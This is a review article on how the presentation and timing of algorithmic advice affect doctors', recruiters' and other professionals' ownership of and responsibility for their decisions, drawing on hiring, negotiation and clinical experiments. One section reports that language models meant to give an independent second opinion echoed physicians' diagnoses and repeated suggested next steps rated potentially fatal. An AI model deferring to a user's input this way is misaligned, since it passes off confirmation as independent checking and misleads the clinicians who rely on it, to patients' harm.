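# How the presentation, timing and explanation of algorithmic advice affect professionals' ownership of their decisions

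## What decision ownership means and how it is measured

Doctors, judges, recruiters and other professionals increasingly make decisions with algorithmic advice, such as a risk score or a suggested diagnosis from a statistical or AI system. The professional still makes the final decision. Decision ownership is the extent to which professionals regard such a decision as their own judgment and themselves as accountable for it. It may depend on the quality of the advice and on how and when the system presents and explains it.

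Suppose an emergency physician is treating a patient with sudden shortness of breath, and a program estimates a 60% chance of a blood clot in the lung. In one hospital, the program's estimate appears at the top of the chart when she opens it, before she has met the patient. In another, she examines the patient and enters her own estimate of 20% before she sees the program's. In a third, the program shows nothing until she tries to discharge the patient. A window with its estimate then blocks the screen until she orders a scan or types a reason for not ordering one. If she orders the scan in all three hospitals, the records will look much alike, but she may regard the scan as her own conclusion in one hospital and as the quickest way to close the window in another.

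Advice-first designs show the algorithm's advice before the professional has formed a judgment, while judgment-first designs ask for the professional's estimate beforehand. A hard stop is an alert that prevents the user from continuing until a condition is met. Advice can be a prediction (an estimate of what is true or will happen), a recommendation of an action, or a flag that points out a feature of the case without recommending an action. A risk can appear as a percentage or as a category such as "high". The screen may also show a confidence score, which is the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct, or an explanation, such as a highlighted region of an X-ray. Under selective display, advice appears only in some cases, such as when it differs from the professional's judgment.

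Some researchers define "advice" more narrowly. *Advice from artificial intelligence*, a review of the field by Baines, Dalal and colleagues (2024), reserves the word for communication with an actual or apparent intent to guide someone's action. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) counts any information from another person or an algorithm, whether or not the source argues for it. The broader sense fits the physician's case better, because a figure of 60% alone is not a recommendation but can still lead to a scan.

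### Ownership and the concepts next to it

Ownership is easy to confuse with several related concepts, and questionnaire wording is a good way to tell them apart. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people from an online panel, few of them experienced negotiators, to prepare for talks with a militia commander who controlled access to a refugee camp. All participants had the case documents, and some also had AI help. They then rated statements about their preparation from 1 to 7. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) measured blame by outsiders, asking observers to divide responsibility and punishment between two members of a team on a slider from 0 to 100.

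| Concept | What it concerns | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Decision ownership | Whether the judgment is one's own | "The final preparation reflected my own reasoning" (Ma and colleagues) |
| Felt responsibility | How responsible one feels for the decision or its outcome | "I felt responsible for the content of the preparation I produced" (Ma and colleagues) |
| Sense of control | Whether one could steer the process | "I had control over how I prepared my negotiation answers" (Ma and colleagues) |
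| Confidence | Whether one thinks the work is good or the decision right | "I am confident that I prepared effectively for this negotiation" (Ma and colleagues) |
| Legal liability | Who must pay or make good under the law | "If this diagnosis is wrong, how likely is a court to hold you liable?" (invented wording) |
| Blame by others | Whom outsiders hold responsible or would punish | "who should assume most of the punishment for the outcome" (*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*) |

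In the negotiation experiment, participants with AI help reported less ownership than those without it, by 0.42 standard deviations, but average ratings of control stayed between 5.04 and 5.12 in all four groups. People evidently felt free to use or ignore what the AI offered, yet felt that the result was less their own. One version of the software let participants direct the AI's analysis piece by piece, and another gave them a finished analysis, but ownership did not differ detectably between the two. Roughly half of the people assigned to each version never finished the study, and dropout rates differed between versions, so the exact effect sizes are somewhat uncertain.

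The result makes more sense if ownership has several sources. Besides control, Ma and colleagues list knowing the thing owned intimately and investing oneself in it. A physician who has taken the patient's history herself has both, even if she has to follow a protocol in ordering the scan. People can also feel ownership of tasks they needed help with. *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) surveyed people about tasks they had done with AI and asked whether they could have managed without it. "Definitely yes" made up 42% of answers for high-ownership tasks and 63% for low-ownership tasks.

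Felt responsibility is harder to separate from ownership because many scales measure the two together. Ma and colleagues included it as one of their three ownership items. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) averaged ratings of ownership, responsibility, personal connection and emotional connection into one score for short stories. The four ratings were highly consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, out of a maximum of 1). A standard workplace questionnaire that *The New Social Image* (2026) drew on also has an accountability subscale. When a combined score falls, a reader cannot tell whether people felt less like the author or less answerable. The difference hardly matters for a short story, but a physician may feel fully answerable for a scan that she would never have thought of herself.

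Professionals interviewed about their work also said they remain responsible when they use AI. One interviewer in *The Interviewer's Perspective* (2026), a study of live AI suggestions during interviews, said that a question he took from the AI was his responsibility because he chose to ask it, but that he would feel "less guilty" if it backfired. Physicians in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said they remain accountable even where they do not fully control how a system works. German trainees in general practice, in *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, rejected delegating clinical responsibility to AI, though some acknowledged that its recommendations could subtly influence their sense of responsibility.

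Professionals in a study will probably say that they are responsible whatever the screen showed them, because their role demands that answer. Questions about guilt, or about whose reasoning a decision reflects, leave more room for presentation to affect the answers.

Legal liability does not depend on how responsible the professional feels. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* uses the philosopher Hans Jonas's distinction between legal responsibility, the obligation to repair damage or compensate for losses, and the sense of responsibility, which involves considering in advance how one's actions may affect others. Because courts decide liability, a questionnaire can measure only what a physician expects a court to do, though that expectation may still influence her decision.

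How responsible people consider a decision-maker does not always match how much they punish that person. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), observers rated decision-makers who followed a human adviser about two points less responsible on a 100-point scale than those who followed an AI, but did not punish them less. Observers can also rate ownership directly, as they did in a vignette experiment on recommendations and decisions, but these ratings measure only how the decision looks to other people.

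### Why following advice is only indirect evidence

Researchers rarely ask participants about ownership of their decisions. Most studies record reliance, meaning how closely the final decision follows the advice, and count any departure from it as an override. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) sets out the usual measures: whether people accept or reject the advice, how often they switch from their initial answer to the system's, and how far they move towards it on a continuous scale.

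None of these measures shows whose decision it was. The physician can follow the 60% because she has gone back to the patient, found a swollen calf and now agrees, in which case she relies on the advice and still owns the decision. She can also override it because a senior colleague wants fewer scans, and feel that the decision belongs to the colleague, so a high override rate is weak evidence of independent judgment. Some people follow advice to share the blame if things go wrong, and *Individuals Adjust Their Degree of Advice Taking to Impress Others* treats the impression a person makes on the adviser as another motive.

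Groups of professionals who rely on AI advice at similar rates can still differ widely in accuracy. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026), 96 licensed physicians each diagnosed ten written cases, saw a diagnosis and rationale from ChatGPT, and could revise their own diagnosis if the two differed. One group read that physician and AI developers shared responsibility equally, while another received reminders about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI. Both groups agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than a control group, with no significant difference between the two on either measure. However, 71.7% of final diagnoses were correct in the group with reminders, compared with 49.6% in the group with equal responsibility.

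Liu and Wu consider it plausible that "equal responsibility" made physicians feel less responsible and therefore less careful, but they acknowledge that they did not measure how responsible physicians felt. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the accuracy figures are also uncertain.

### The weight of advice

When both the advice and the judgment are numbers, researchers usually express reliance as the weight of advice:

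weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

In the judgment-first hospital, the physician starts at 20% and the program shows 60%. If she settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of the 40 points between the two estimates, so the weight is 10/40, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

A value of 0.25 is low but not unusual in this literature. Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when it suggested good advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports an average of 0.38 for forecasts made with advice from a single AI system, of the kind it calls enterprise AI.

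The formula has some limitations. If the physician had started at 60%, the denominator would be zero and the weight undefined. *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of advice-taking in patients with schizophrenia, excluded 2.33% of its answers for this reason. The weight also makes no sense when the final estimate lies outside the range between the initial estimate and the advice. When the initial estimate is close to the advice, a small change can produce a large weight, so moving from 58% to 60% counts as complete adoption.

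An average can also hide how a person uses advice. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* (Love, Gronau and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who ignores the advice seven times in ten and adopts it outright the other three times. That person's average weight is 0.3, even though they never compromise. The study's 89 participants, students and members of an online panel who estimated proportions of coloured pixels with machine advice, mostly did compromise. The pattern may matter more than the average for ownership, because a physician who adopts the advice outright for three patients in ten is in a different position from one who shifts a little on every patient.

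Advice-first arrangements raise a more basic difficulty, because the physician who sees the 60% when she opens the chart has no initial estimate. Asking her later what she would have thought without it does not help, since she has already seen it. Researchers have to assign people at random to different arrangements and compare the groups. In one hiring experiment, they showed participants a ranking of applicants either before or after the participants had read about the applicants.

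In a hypothetical study, physicians without advice put the risk at 20% on average, those who make an estimate before seeing the advice end at 30%, and those who see the advice first end at 45%. Showing the advice first therefore raises the average final estimate by 15 percentage points. These averages don't show which physicians in the advice-first group were influenced, or whether a few were influenced a great deal. The 15-point difference also includes any effect of writing down an estimate, such as reluctance to abandon it.

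There is less evidence on arrangements that show the advice first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Twenty asked for a judgment before showing the advice, while only four, some of them in papers that used both arrangements, showed the advice from the start. Lay people or crowd workers took part in 20 of the 22, so the review provides little evidence about how professionals behave.

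Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. A weight of 0.25 could reflect either. If 60% of similar patients turn out to have a clot, the physician should have moved her estimate further. If only a quarter do, she moved it slightly too far. One patient's outcome cannot show which rate is right, which is partly why studies of over-reliance favour tasks with a single correct answer.

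Even then, studies count over-reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis explain that if a physician misses a fracture, the program misses it too, and she keeps her answer, the traditional method counts this as over-reliance, although the advice changed nothing. A newer method includes only cases where either the person or the system was initially right and the other was wrong. Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional method and ten used the newer one, so two studies can report different rates of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

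### Belief, work and the cost of an error

Suppose physicians who see the 60% figure at the top of the chart order more scans than colleagues who see it later. Competing explanations for this difference have different implications for ownership.

The number may change what the physician believes. If she sees the 60% early, her own estimate may stay close to it, and a confidence score beside it may persuade her that the program is right. She then orders the scan because she thinks the patient probably has a clot. She could feel no less ownership of the decision, even though the advice shaped her view.

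Alternatively, the presentation may change how much of the work she does herself. With an answer already on the screen, she might take a shorter history and consider fewer other causes. If ownership depends on knowing the case and putting effort into it, she will then feel less ownership of the decision, even when the advice matches what she would have concluded alone.

The remaining possibility is that presentation changes the consequences of an error for the clinician. If she discharges the patient against a documented recommendation and the patient dies, others can see that she ignored it, whereas if she follows the advice and it proves wrong, she can point to it in her defense. She may therefore order a scan that she privately considers unnecessary, relying on the advice while having very little ownership of the decision.

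A careful experiment can partly separate these explanations. Researchers can ask for the physician's estimate separately from her order. If the estimate stays at 20% while scans increase, a change in belief cannot be the reason, and the consequences of an error become a more likely explanation. Researchers can also leave some participants' overrides unrecorded and see whether the effect disappears. They can time the examination, or test what she remembers of the patient, to find out whether she did less of the work. The explanations may all be true at once, though, and someone who examines a patient less thoroughly will often form a different belief as well.

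Liu and Wu's reminders illustrate the difficulty. A reminder of responsibility at the moment of disagreement could make an error seem more serious, or it could just prompt the physician to re-examine the case. A plain statement that physicians bore full responsibility barely changed accuracy, which was 59.6%, compared with 59.2% in the control group. This is weak evidence against the idea that stating responsibility is enough to improve decisions, but the study was a simulation, so no patient could be harmed and no court could hold a physician to the statement.

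## A ranking of applicants shown before or after reading about them

Few experiments vary when advice appears and also ask people how responsible they feel. *Changing the means of managerial work* (Langer, König and Busch, 2020) did both in a laboratory study of hiring in Germany. The 122 participants were interested in human resources but were not working hiring managers, and 71% were students, mostly of psychology or business.

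Participants imagined they were hiring sales managers for a telecommunications company. In each of five rounds, they could listen to recordings of about a minute each in which six applicants introduced themselves, then chose one to hire. Two of the three groups also received a ranking that sorted the applicants into A (high job fit), B (medium) and C (low), with two people in each category. The advice-first group (36 people) saw the ranking before opening the recordings. The judgment-first group (44 people) made an initial choice, then saw the ranking and could revise that choice. The third group (42 people) never saw a ranking.

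The researchers told participants that an automated system had analysed the recordings. In fact, the researchers had written the applicants' scripts to suit the job well, moderately or badly, and 25 people in a preliminary study could tell the categories apart. The ranking was therefore always accurate, but the researchers did not tell participants how reliable it was.

After the first, third and fifth rounds, participants rated statements such as "I feel responsible for the outcome of this hiring decision" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These statements measure felt responsibility, and the questionnaire did not measure decision ownership separately.

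Langer and colleagues expected the advice-first group to feel less responsible. People who start from a ranking may give the system part of the credit for the result. Seeing the ranking first may also reduce their autonomy by suggesting whom to favour, and research on job design links reduced autonomy to reduced responsibility. Even a hiring manager who studies every applicant carefully and then agrees with the system may feel that it had made the decision before she began.

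### Responsibility, satisfaction and self-efficacy

The responsibility and satisfaction figures below are averages of the three ratings. Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can do a task well, and the self-efficacy figures show how much that belief rose over the experiment.

| Outcome | No ranking | Ranking first | Ranking after an initial choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility (1–7) | 5.68 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
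| Satisfaction with the decision (1–7) | 5.72 | 5.76 | 5.99 |
| Rise in self-efficacy for this task | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Rise in self-efficacy for personnel selection generally | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.69 |
| Chose an A applicant, rounds 1–3 | 79% | 83% | 84% |

Felt responsibility did not differ significantly between the groups. The advice-first group scored 0.13 standard deviations below the other two combined, which could easily be due to chance. By the final round, its average (5.77) was slightly higher than that of the group without a ranking (5.67).

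The judgment-first group was 0.46 standard deviations more satisfied than the others combined (confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). The advice-first group was about as satisfied as people who saw no ranking. In a plan registered before the study, the researchers had predicted lower satisfaction in the advice-first group. They later replaced that prediction with the one the data supported, saying it had a stronger theoretical basis. The satisfaction scale included the statement "This was the right decision", so it measures something closer to confidence than to ownership.

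Self-efficacy rose faster in the judgment-first group than in the other groups, by about half a standard deviation on both scales. The advice-first group also became more confident about the task, which the researchers had not predicted. People who saw no ranking finished with the same average confidence in the task as after the first round.

The rankings did not significantly improve accuracy or speed. Participants did not simply copy them. In the second round, 28% of the advice-first group overrode correct advice and hired someone from outside the A category.

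### Autonomy or agreement

The judgment-first arrangement may have increased satisfaction by preserving people's autonomy, because they assessed the applicants and made a choice before seeing the ranking. Another possible explanation is that people like to hear that they were right. Langer and colleagues report that the ranking confirmed participants' initial choices in 84% of cases. Participants received no scores, so the ranking was the closest thing they had to feedback.

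The group without a ranking helps to separate these explanations. Its members assessed the applicants and chose entirely for themselves. If autonomy alone raised satisfaction, they should have been about as satisfied as the judgment-first group, but they were no more satisfied than the advice-first group. Agreement with the ranking does not seem to be enough either, because most advice-first participants also chose an A applicant, but had recorded no earlier choice that the ranking could confirm. Most plausibly, people were more satisfied when they formed a judgment and then learned that the ranking matched it.

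This evidence is indirect because the researchers did not measure autonomy. Participants who judged first also had a second chance to think about each decision, which may have raised their satisfaction whether or not the ranking agreed with them. Repeating the experiment with a ranking that contradicted a random half of the initial choices would show how much satisfaction depends on agreement.

The advice-first group has no figure comparable to the 84%, but the effect of an early ranking can be roughly estimated by comparing that group with the one that had no ranking. People without a ranking chose A applicants 79% of the time in the first three rounds, compared with 83% in the advice-first group, so the early ranking probably changed few decisions.

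Langer later co-authored an experiment that did measure autonomy, *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024). In it, 274 people from an online panel oversaw a simulated delivery drone in ten critical situations. Each situation had six possible actions, and an AI system let participants select all six, four, two or only one. People with only one selectable action reported less autonomy and found the task less meaningful than people with two or more, and both effects grew over time. The people with one action also made more accurate decisions, because that action was always correct.

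The ranking left advice-first participants free to hire any of the six applicants, and even those who trusted it completely had to choose between two A applicants. They may therefore have kept enough autonomy to feel fully responsible. A system that put forward one applicant and hid the other five would be a harder test. However, Faas and colleagues did not include felt responsibility among their research questions, so their results cannot show how such a system would affect it.

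### How much the responsibility result can show

Langer and colleagues chose their sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller one. The confidence interval for the difference in felt responsibility runs from 0.26 standard deviations higher in the advice-first group to 0.52 lower. AI help lowered ownership by 0.42 standard deviations in Ma and colleagues' negotiation experiment, and a drop of that size in felt responsibility would fall within this interval. The hiring result is therefore good evidence only against a large effect, and only under similar conditions.

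Under those conditions, the ranking could do little to weaken anyone's sense of responsibility. The task was easy enough that, from the fourth round, nearly everyone in all three groups chose an A applicant. People who can hear for themselves which applicants are suitable have little reason to credit the system with finding them.

The ranking did not save much work either. In the first round, the advice-first group averaged 442 seconds, slightly more than the 423 seconds averaged by the group without a ranking. By the last round, all three groups averaged less than 280 seconds, which is too short to play six one-minute recordings in full, so people were evidently taking shortcuts, including those without a ranking. If a sense of ownership depends partly on the work a person puts in, the experiment did little to create a difference between the groups.

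It also never had participants follow advice that turned out to be bad. Someone who hires the applicant the system ranked first and later sees that person fail may feel less responsible than someone who chose alone, or may feel just as responsible and regret following the ranking. Langer and colleagues suggest that a less reliable ranking could confuse judgment-first users and lead them to reconsider good choices, which might eliminate their advantage in satisfaction.

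In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked participants to preselect job applicants using an AI-based dashboard. Participants who had first read about possible system errors checked the information more thoroughly than those who had read only general information. Those who had read that they were responsible for the decision checked no more thoroughly than the general-information group. This result concerns checking behaviour, so it does not show whether the reminder changed how responsible participants felt.

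Whether the participants are students or recruiters also matters, although it is hard to say in which direction. Students have nothing to lose from a bad hire in a laboratory. Recruiters may feel more responsible because the consequences are real, or they may welcome a ranking that they can use to justify their decision if the hire goes wrong. Recruiters also have other work to do, which Langer and colleagues expect would make them more tempted to follow an early ranking.

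The researchers offer two explanations for the similar responsibility ratings. All the groups may have felt autonomous, or participants may have understood that they could not hand responsibility to an automated system. The second explanation would apply at least as strongly to professionals, who must call themselves responsible as part of their role.

### Evidence from recruiters and leaders

No one appears to have published a replication with working recruiters or managers. *Recruiters prefer expert recommendations over digital hiring algorithm* (2020) studied 135 recruitment professionals, but it compared an algorithm's recommendations with a co-worker's and did not vary when the recommendations appeared.

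The closest evidence from professionals comes from *Resume-ing Control* (Surati, Bellini and Black, 2026), an interview study of 22 people in the United States who used generative AI in hiring. Most said they remained in control of their decisions. One senior recruiter described an AI agent that screened applications before she saw them. She said she could "almost blindly" move the 15% it approved on to an interview, but she still felt in control because she was "still the responsible one" and the bot did only what she told it to do.

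Her arrangement gives the system far more influence than the laboratory ranking had, because it determines which applicants she meets. She still describes herself as responsible, because she instructs the tool. The students in the German experiment had no such role in producing their ranking. A recruiter who sets up the system herself might therefore feel responsible for its selections even when she has not examined the applicants.

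Surati and colleagues argue that recruiters underestimate how much AI shapes their decisions. Several of their interviewees used it to write job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, or to summarise what candidates had said. One passed the AI's interview summaries to the hiring manager and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts. A manager who reads such a summary first may never form an independent view of the interview, even if she would accept responsibility for the hire.

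The interviews cannot show what effect timing had because they included no comparison group. Recruiters may also have been reluctant to admit that they had given up control. The researchers tried to reduce this reluctance by presenting AI use as normal, but they still relied on recruiters' recollections of their own work.

A newer trial involves people in leadership roles, but it addresses a different question. Rønning (2026), in *An Experimental Study of AI Decision Support and Human Judgment*, registered an online experiment for people with at least a year of formal responsibility for leading or directing others' work. Each participant works through three short cases:

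- The first case asks for the value of a warehouse whose seller has suggested an inflated price.
- The second asks how likely it is that a job candidate who passed a test belongs to an elite 1%. The answer is only about 16%, because far more ordinary candidates than elite ones pass.
- The third asks whether to continue an expensive project that now has poor prospects.

The treatment group answers each case, sees AI advice and may revise its answer. The control group gets advice only in the third case. The advice in the first two cases is sound, but in the third it recommends a full commercial launch because the company has already spent so much. Rønning's main outcome is how far participants move towards or away from this misleading recommendation. If the treatment group moves further towards it, this would suggest that receiving good advice earlier increases over-reliance. Participants in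 the German hiring experiment had five rounds of good advice but never faced a misleading ranking.

In Rønning's trial, everyone who receives advice answers first, so no group sees the advice before answering. The trial records confidence, mental effort and time, but its listed measures don't include felt responsibility. Data collection ended in September 2026 with 102 eligible leaders, about half the planned 200, and Rønning has not posted any results.

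## Clinicians who diagnose before or after seeing the AI's answer

In the German hiring experiment, the timing of the advice made no clear difference to how responsible participants felt, but most of them were students and the ranking was always right. Two later medical experiments used AI systems that sometimes made mistakes, and compared showing working clinicians the AI's advice before and after they made their own judgment. The researchers measured reliance, accuracy, time and confidence, but did not ask the clinicians how responsible they felt or whether they considered a diagnosis their own, so the results are only indirect evidence about ownership.

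### Dog X-rays with an early or late AI reading

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, studied veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Nineteen completed the task of examining 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. For each finding, they estimated how likely it was to be present, decided whether to report it and said whether they would want a colleague's opinion. An AI system also scored the likelihood of each finding, and a red triangle flagged any that scored 60% or more.

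Eleven radiologists saw the AI's scores and flags together with the X-ray. The other eight first recorded provisional answers for all 33 findings, then clicked a button to see the AI's output and could change their answers.

| Outcome | AI output from the start | AI output after a provisional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Reported a finding that the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
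| Final answer was correct | 91% | 90% |
| Wanted a second opinion on a finding they reported but the AI did not flag | 11% | 6% |
| Found the AI useful (share of X-rays) | 36% | 17% |
| Said the AI increased their confidence (1–7) | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| Said the AI made them faster (1–7) | 4.2 | 2.5 |

Overall agreement with the AI differed by only two percentage points, partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays and the radiologists and the AI usually agreed that they were absent. The gap was wider for findings that the AI flagged. Fogliato and colleagues treated results as significant at the 10% level, which is looser than the usual 5%. Both differences in agreement were significant at that level, but the difference in usefulness narrowly missed it.

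The red triangle itself seems to have influenced radiologists. In the advice-first group, the chance that a radiologist reported a finding jumped by 24 percentage points where the score reached 60% and the triangle appeared. In the judgment-first group, it jumped by 11 points. Those radiologists had recorded almost all their final answers before seeing any triangles, so most of their jump must come from the findings themselves. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's effect than the full 24-point jump.

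Seeing the AI's flags first mainly affected how often radiologists reported less serious findings. When the AI flagged a finding that did not need immediate care, radiologists who saw the flag first reported the finding 76% of the time, compared with 65% for those who made their own judgment first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. The researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results, but they plausibly suggest that radiologists may have looked harder when an animal's life could depend on the answer.

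The AI was right about 94% of findings, more often than either group of radiologists, so following it more closely should have made the advice-first group more accurate. Among findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the correct answer is most certain, the advice-first group was right 96% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 94% for the judgment-first group. When the AI was wrong, the advice-first group was right 62% of the time, compared with 66% for the judgment-first group. These differences are small for a study of 19 people, but they suggest that seeing the advice early made radiologists rely on it more, whether it was right or wrong.

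Radiologists who made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer revised only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, and about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI. They were also less likely than radiologists who saw the AI's answer first to consult a colleague when they noticed something the AI had not flagged. The gap was larger for critical findings, with consultation rates of 9% and 22% respectively, but these percentages are uncertain because some radiologists never asked for a second opinion.

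In the study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists who recorded a finding before seeing the AI's advice requested second opinions less often when the AI disagreed than those who saw the advice first. The study used these requests as an indirect measure of confidence, but the radiologists' own likelihood estimates do not support the conclusion that the judgment-first group was more confident. For findings that radiologists reported and the AI did not flag, the average estimate was 77% in the judgment-first group and 75% in the advice-first group. The judgment-first group may have been no more certain that they were right, but less willing to reconsider the finding.

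The extra step did not measurably slow the work. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, although times varied widely between radiologists. Radiologists who made their own judgment first often spent little time on the AI's output after revealing it, which would explain both the similar times and the low usefulness ratings.

### Anchoring and commitment

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first estimate one considers. It would explain why physicians in the earlier hypothetical study gave a final estimate of 45% when they saw the program's 60% first, but 30% when they started from their own 20%. Asking physicians for their judgment first does not remove anchoring, because their own estimate can become the anchor.

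Once a clinician has entered an estimate of 20%, she has a further reason to keep it, because changing it means undoing finished work and accepting that she may have been wrong. Fogliato and colleagues cite research showing that people find it hard to abandon a decision they have put effort into, and that they look for evidence that confirms it. People also tend to feel more regret after reversing a decision, even when the reversal led to a better result. Returning to a completed X-ray takes mental effort too, much like resuming a task after an interruption.

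A clinician can anchor on an estimate that she has only in her head, but her commitment to it is likely to be stronger once she has recorded it. Researchers could separate the two effects by asking some clinicians to settle on a diagnosis privately and others to enter it. Fogliato and colleagues did not do this, so their results cannot show which effect kept the radiologists from revising.

The radiologists may also have had good reasons to keep their answers. According to the reference readings, only 52% of the findings that the AI flagged were present. The system was accurate overall mainly because it correctly left many absent findings unflagged. A radiologist who had looked carefully and seen nothing could reasonably ignore a flag, since nearly half of the AI's flags were wrong.

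The low revision rate is therefore weak evidence about ownership, as are other measures of reliance. A radiologist who barely looks at the AI's flag because they have already finished reading the X-ray may feel that the diagnosis is theirs just as strongly as one who considers the flag and rejects it.

### Physicians with a first or second opinion from a language model

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. For each case, they proposed three diagnoses with evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. They received advice from a version of GPT-4 with custom instructions.

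The 27 physicians in the advice-first group entered the case into the AI system and saw its answer before writing their own. The 43 in the judgment-first group first wrote their answers using conventional resources such as Google and medical reference sites. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system, read its response, and revised or kept their answers.

In both groups, the system could also produce a synthesis of the two views, a table that listed each possible diagnosis, showed whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed it, and briefly critiqued the evidence. The judgment-first group saw it immediately after the AI's recommendations, except in the 10% of cases where the software left it out despite its instructions. The advice-first group could choose to see it after reviewing the AI's output. Physicians could then question the system about any of this.

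Physician graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing its source. Scores averaged 85% of the available points in the advice-first group, 82% in the judgment-first group and 75% among physicians using only conventional resources. The AI's answers averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of the physicians who used it.

The 75% comes from the answers the judgment-first group gave before consulting the AI. Their gain of about seven points therefore includes any benefit from looking at a case again. A group that reconsidered its answers without AI advice would have shown how large that benefit was.

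The three-point difference between the two arrangements was not significant. Its confidence interval runs from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the advice first, and Everett and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 points. The advice-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, which are the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient. This result needs confirmation because it was a secondary outcome with a wide confidence interval (1.1 to 16 points).

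Physicians who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer were far more willing to revise than the veterinary radiologists had been. After they saw the AI's answer, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. A third of these physicians entered only the required material into the system, compared with 11% of those who saw the AI's answer first, but everyone in that third still changed something in their answers.

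The final survey covered enjoyment, collaboration, confidence and willingness to use the tool at work. About 96% of physicians in each group agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Everett and colleagues also found that physicians who diagnosed before seeing the AI's answer more often thanked the system or praised its ideas. These physicians may have been assessing the AI's answer as a colleague's contribution to their own work, but thanking a program is weak evidence of ownership.

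### Whether the AI's second opinion was independent

A second opinion is most useful when the first has not influenced it. The system was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers. Everett and colleagues suspected that it had not done so, and compared what it wrote with and without a physician's answers.

The researchers compared 29 cases from each group, matched by the patient described. In the judgment-first cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the AI had seen only the case, its list included all three of the matched physician's diagnoses 3% of the time. For next steps, the lists overlapped completely 52% of the time with the physician's input and 24% without it. The comparison covers only two of the six patients, and the researchers made it after noticing the pattern,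 but the difference in diagnoses is too large to dismiss.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, provides stronger evidence. It tested language models on the same cases with and without a clinician's reasoning. In data from the physician trial, the share of GPT-4o's responses that included at least three of the clinician's diagnoses rose from 8.3% to 79.4% when its input included those diagnoses.

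The clinician's reasoning helped or harmed the models' diagnoses depending on its quality. Across 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight models, expert reasoning raised the models' rate of listing the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Part of this gain came from models repeating the expert's list, which contained the correct diagnosis. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models' rate of listing it fell by an average of 5.4 points. GPT-4o's rate fell by almost 30 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal.

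This weakens an important argument for having physicians diagnose before they see the AI's answer. A physician who sees the AI list her own three diagnoses may take that as confirmation from a separate source, and the synthesis will credit those diagnoses to "both". Her confidence then rises although she has learned little. She may also still feel strongly that the decision is hers, because the AI's answer resembles her own, even when both are wrong.

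Developers can avoid much of the problem by having the system produce and store its answer before it receives the physician's. Lopez and colleagues also found that telling the model that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy that three newer models had lost to misleading input. The radiologist's provisional answers could not mislead the veterinary system, because it received only the X-ray.

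### Why the two clinical studies need not conflict

Clinicians who saw the AI's advice first were more accurate overall by one point in the veterinary study and three points in the physician trial, but neither difference was significant. The studies seem to reach different conclusions because the researchers emphasised different outcomes. Fogliato and colleagues focused on how often people agreed with the AI, so their veterinary study seems to show that judging first makes clinicians ignore it. Everett and colleagues focused on the quality of the final answer, so their trial seems to show that physicians benefit from the AI in either order.

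Showing the AI's answer first would also be expected to give a small advantage when the AI is more accurate than the clinicians, because relying on it more raises their average score even though they accept more of its errors. If the AI were less accurate than the clinicians, the same reliance would lower the average.

Several factors probably explain why the physicians were much more willing to revise than the radiologists. The radiologists had to sort through 33 yes-or-no answers per X-ray, most of them obvious, and about half of the AI's flags were false alarms. The physicians worked on open-ended cases where the AI alone scored well above them, and they could find a new diagnosis or a useful test in its answer without rejecting anything they had written. Their trial also required them to decide explicitly whether to revise, and the synthesis set out points of disagreement with reasons.

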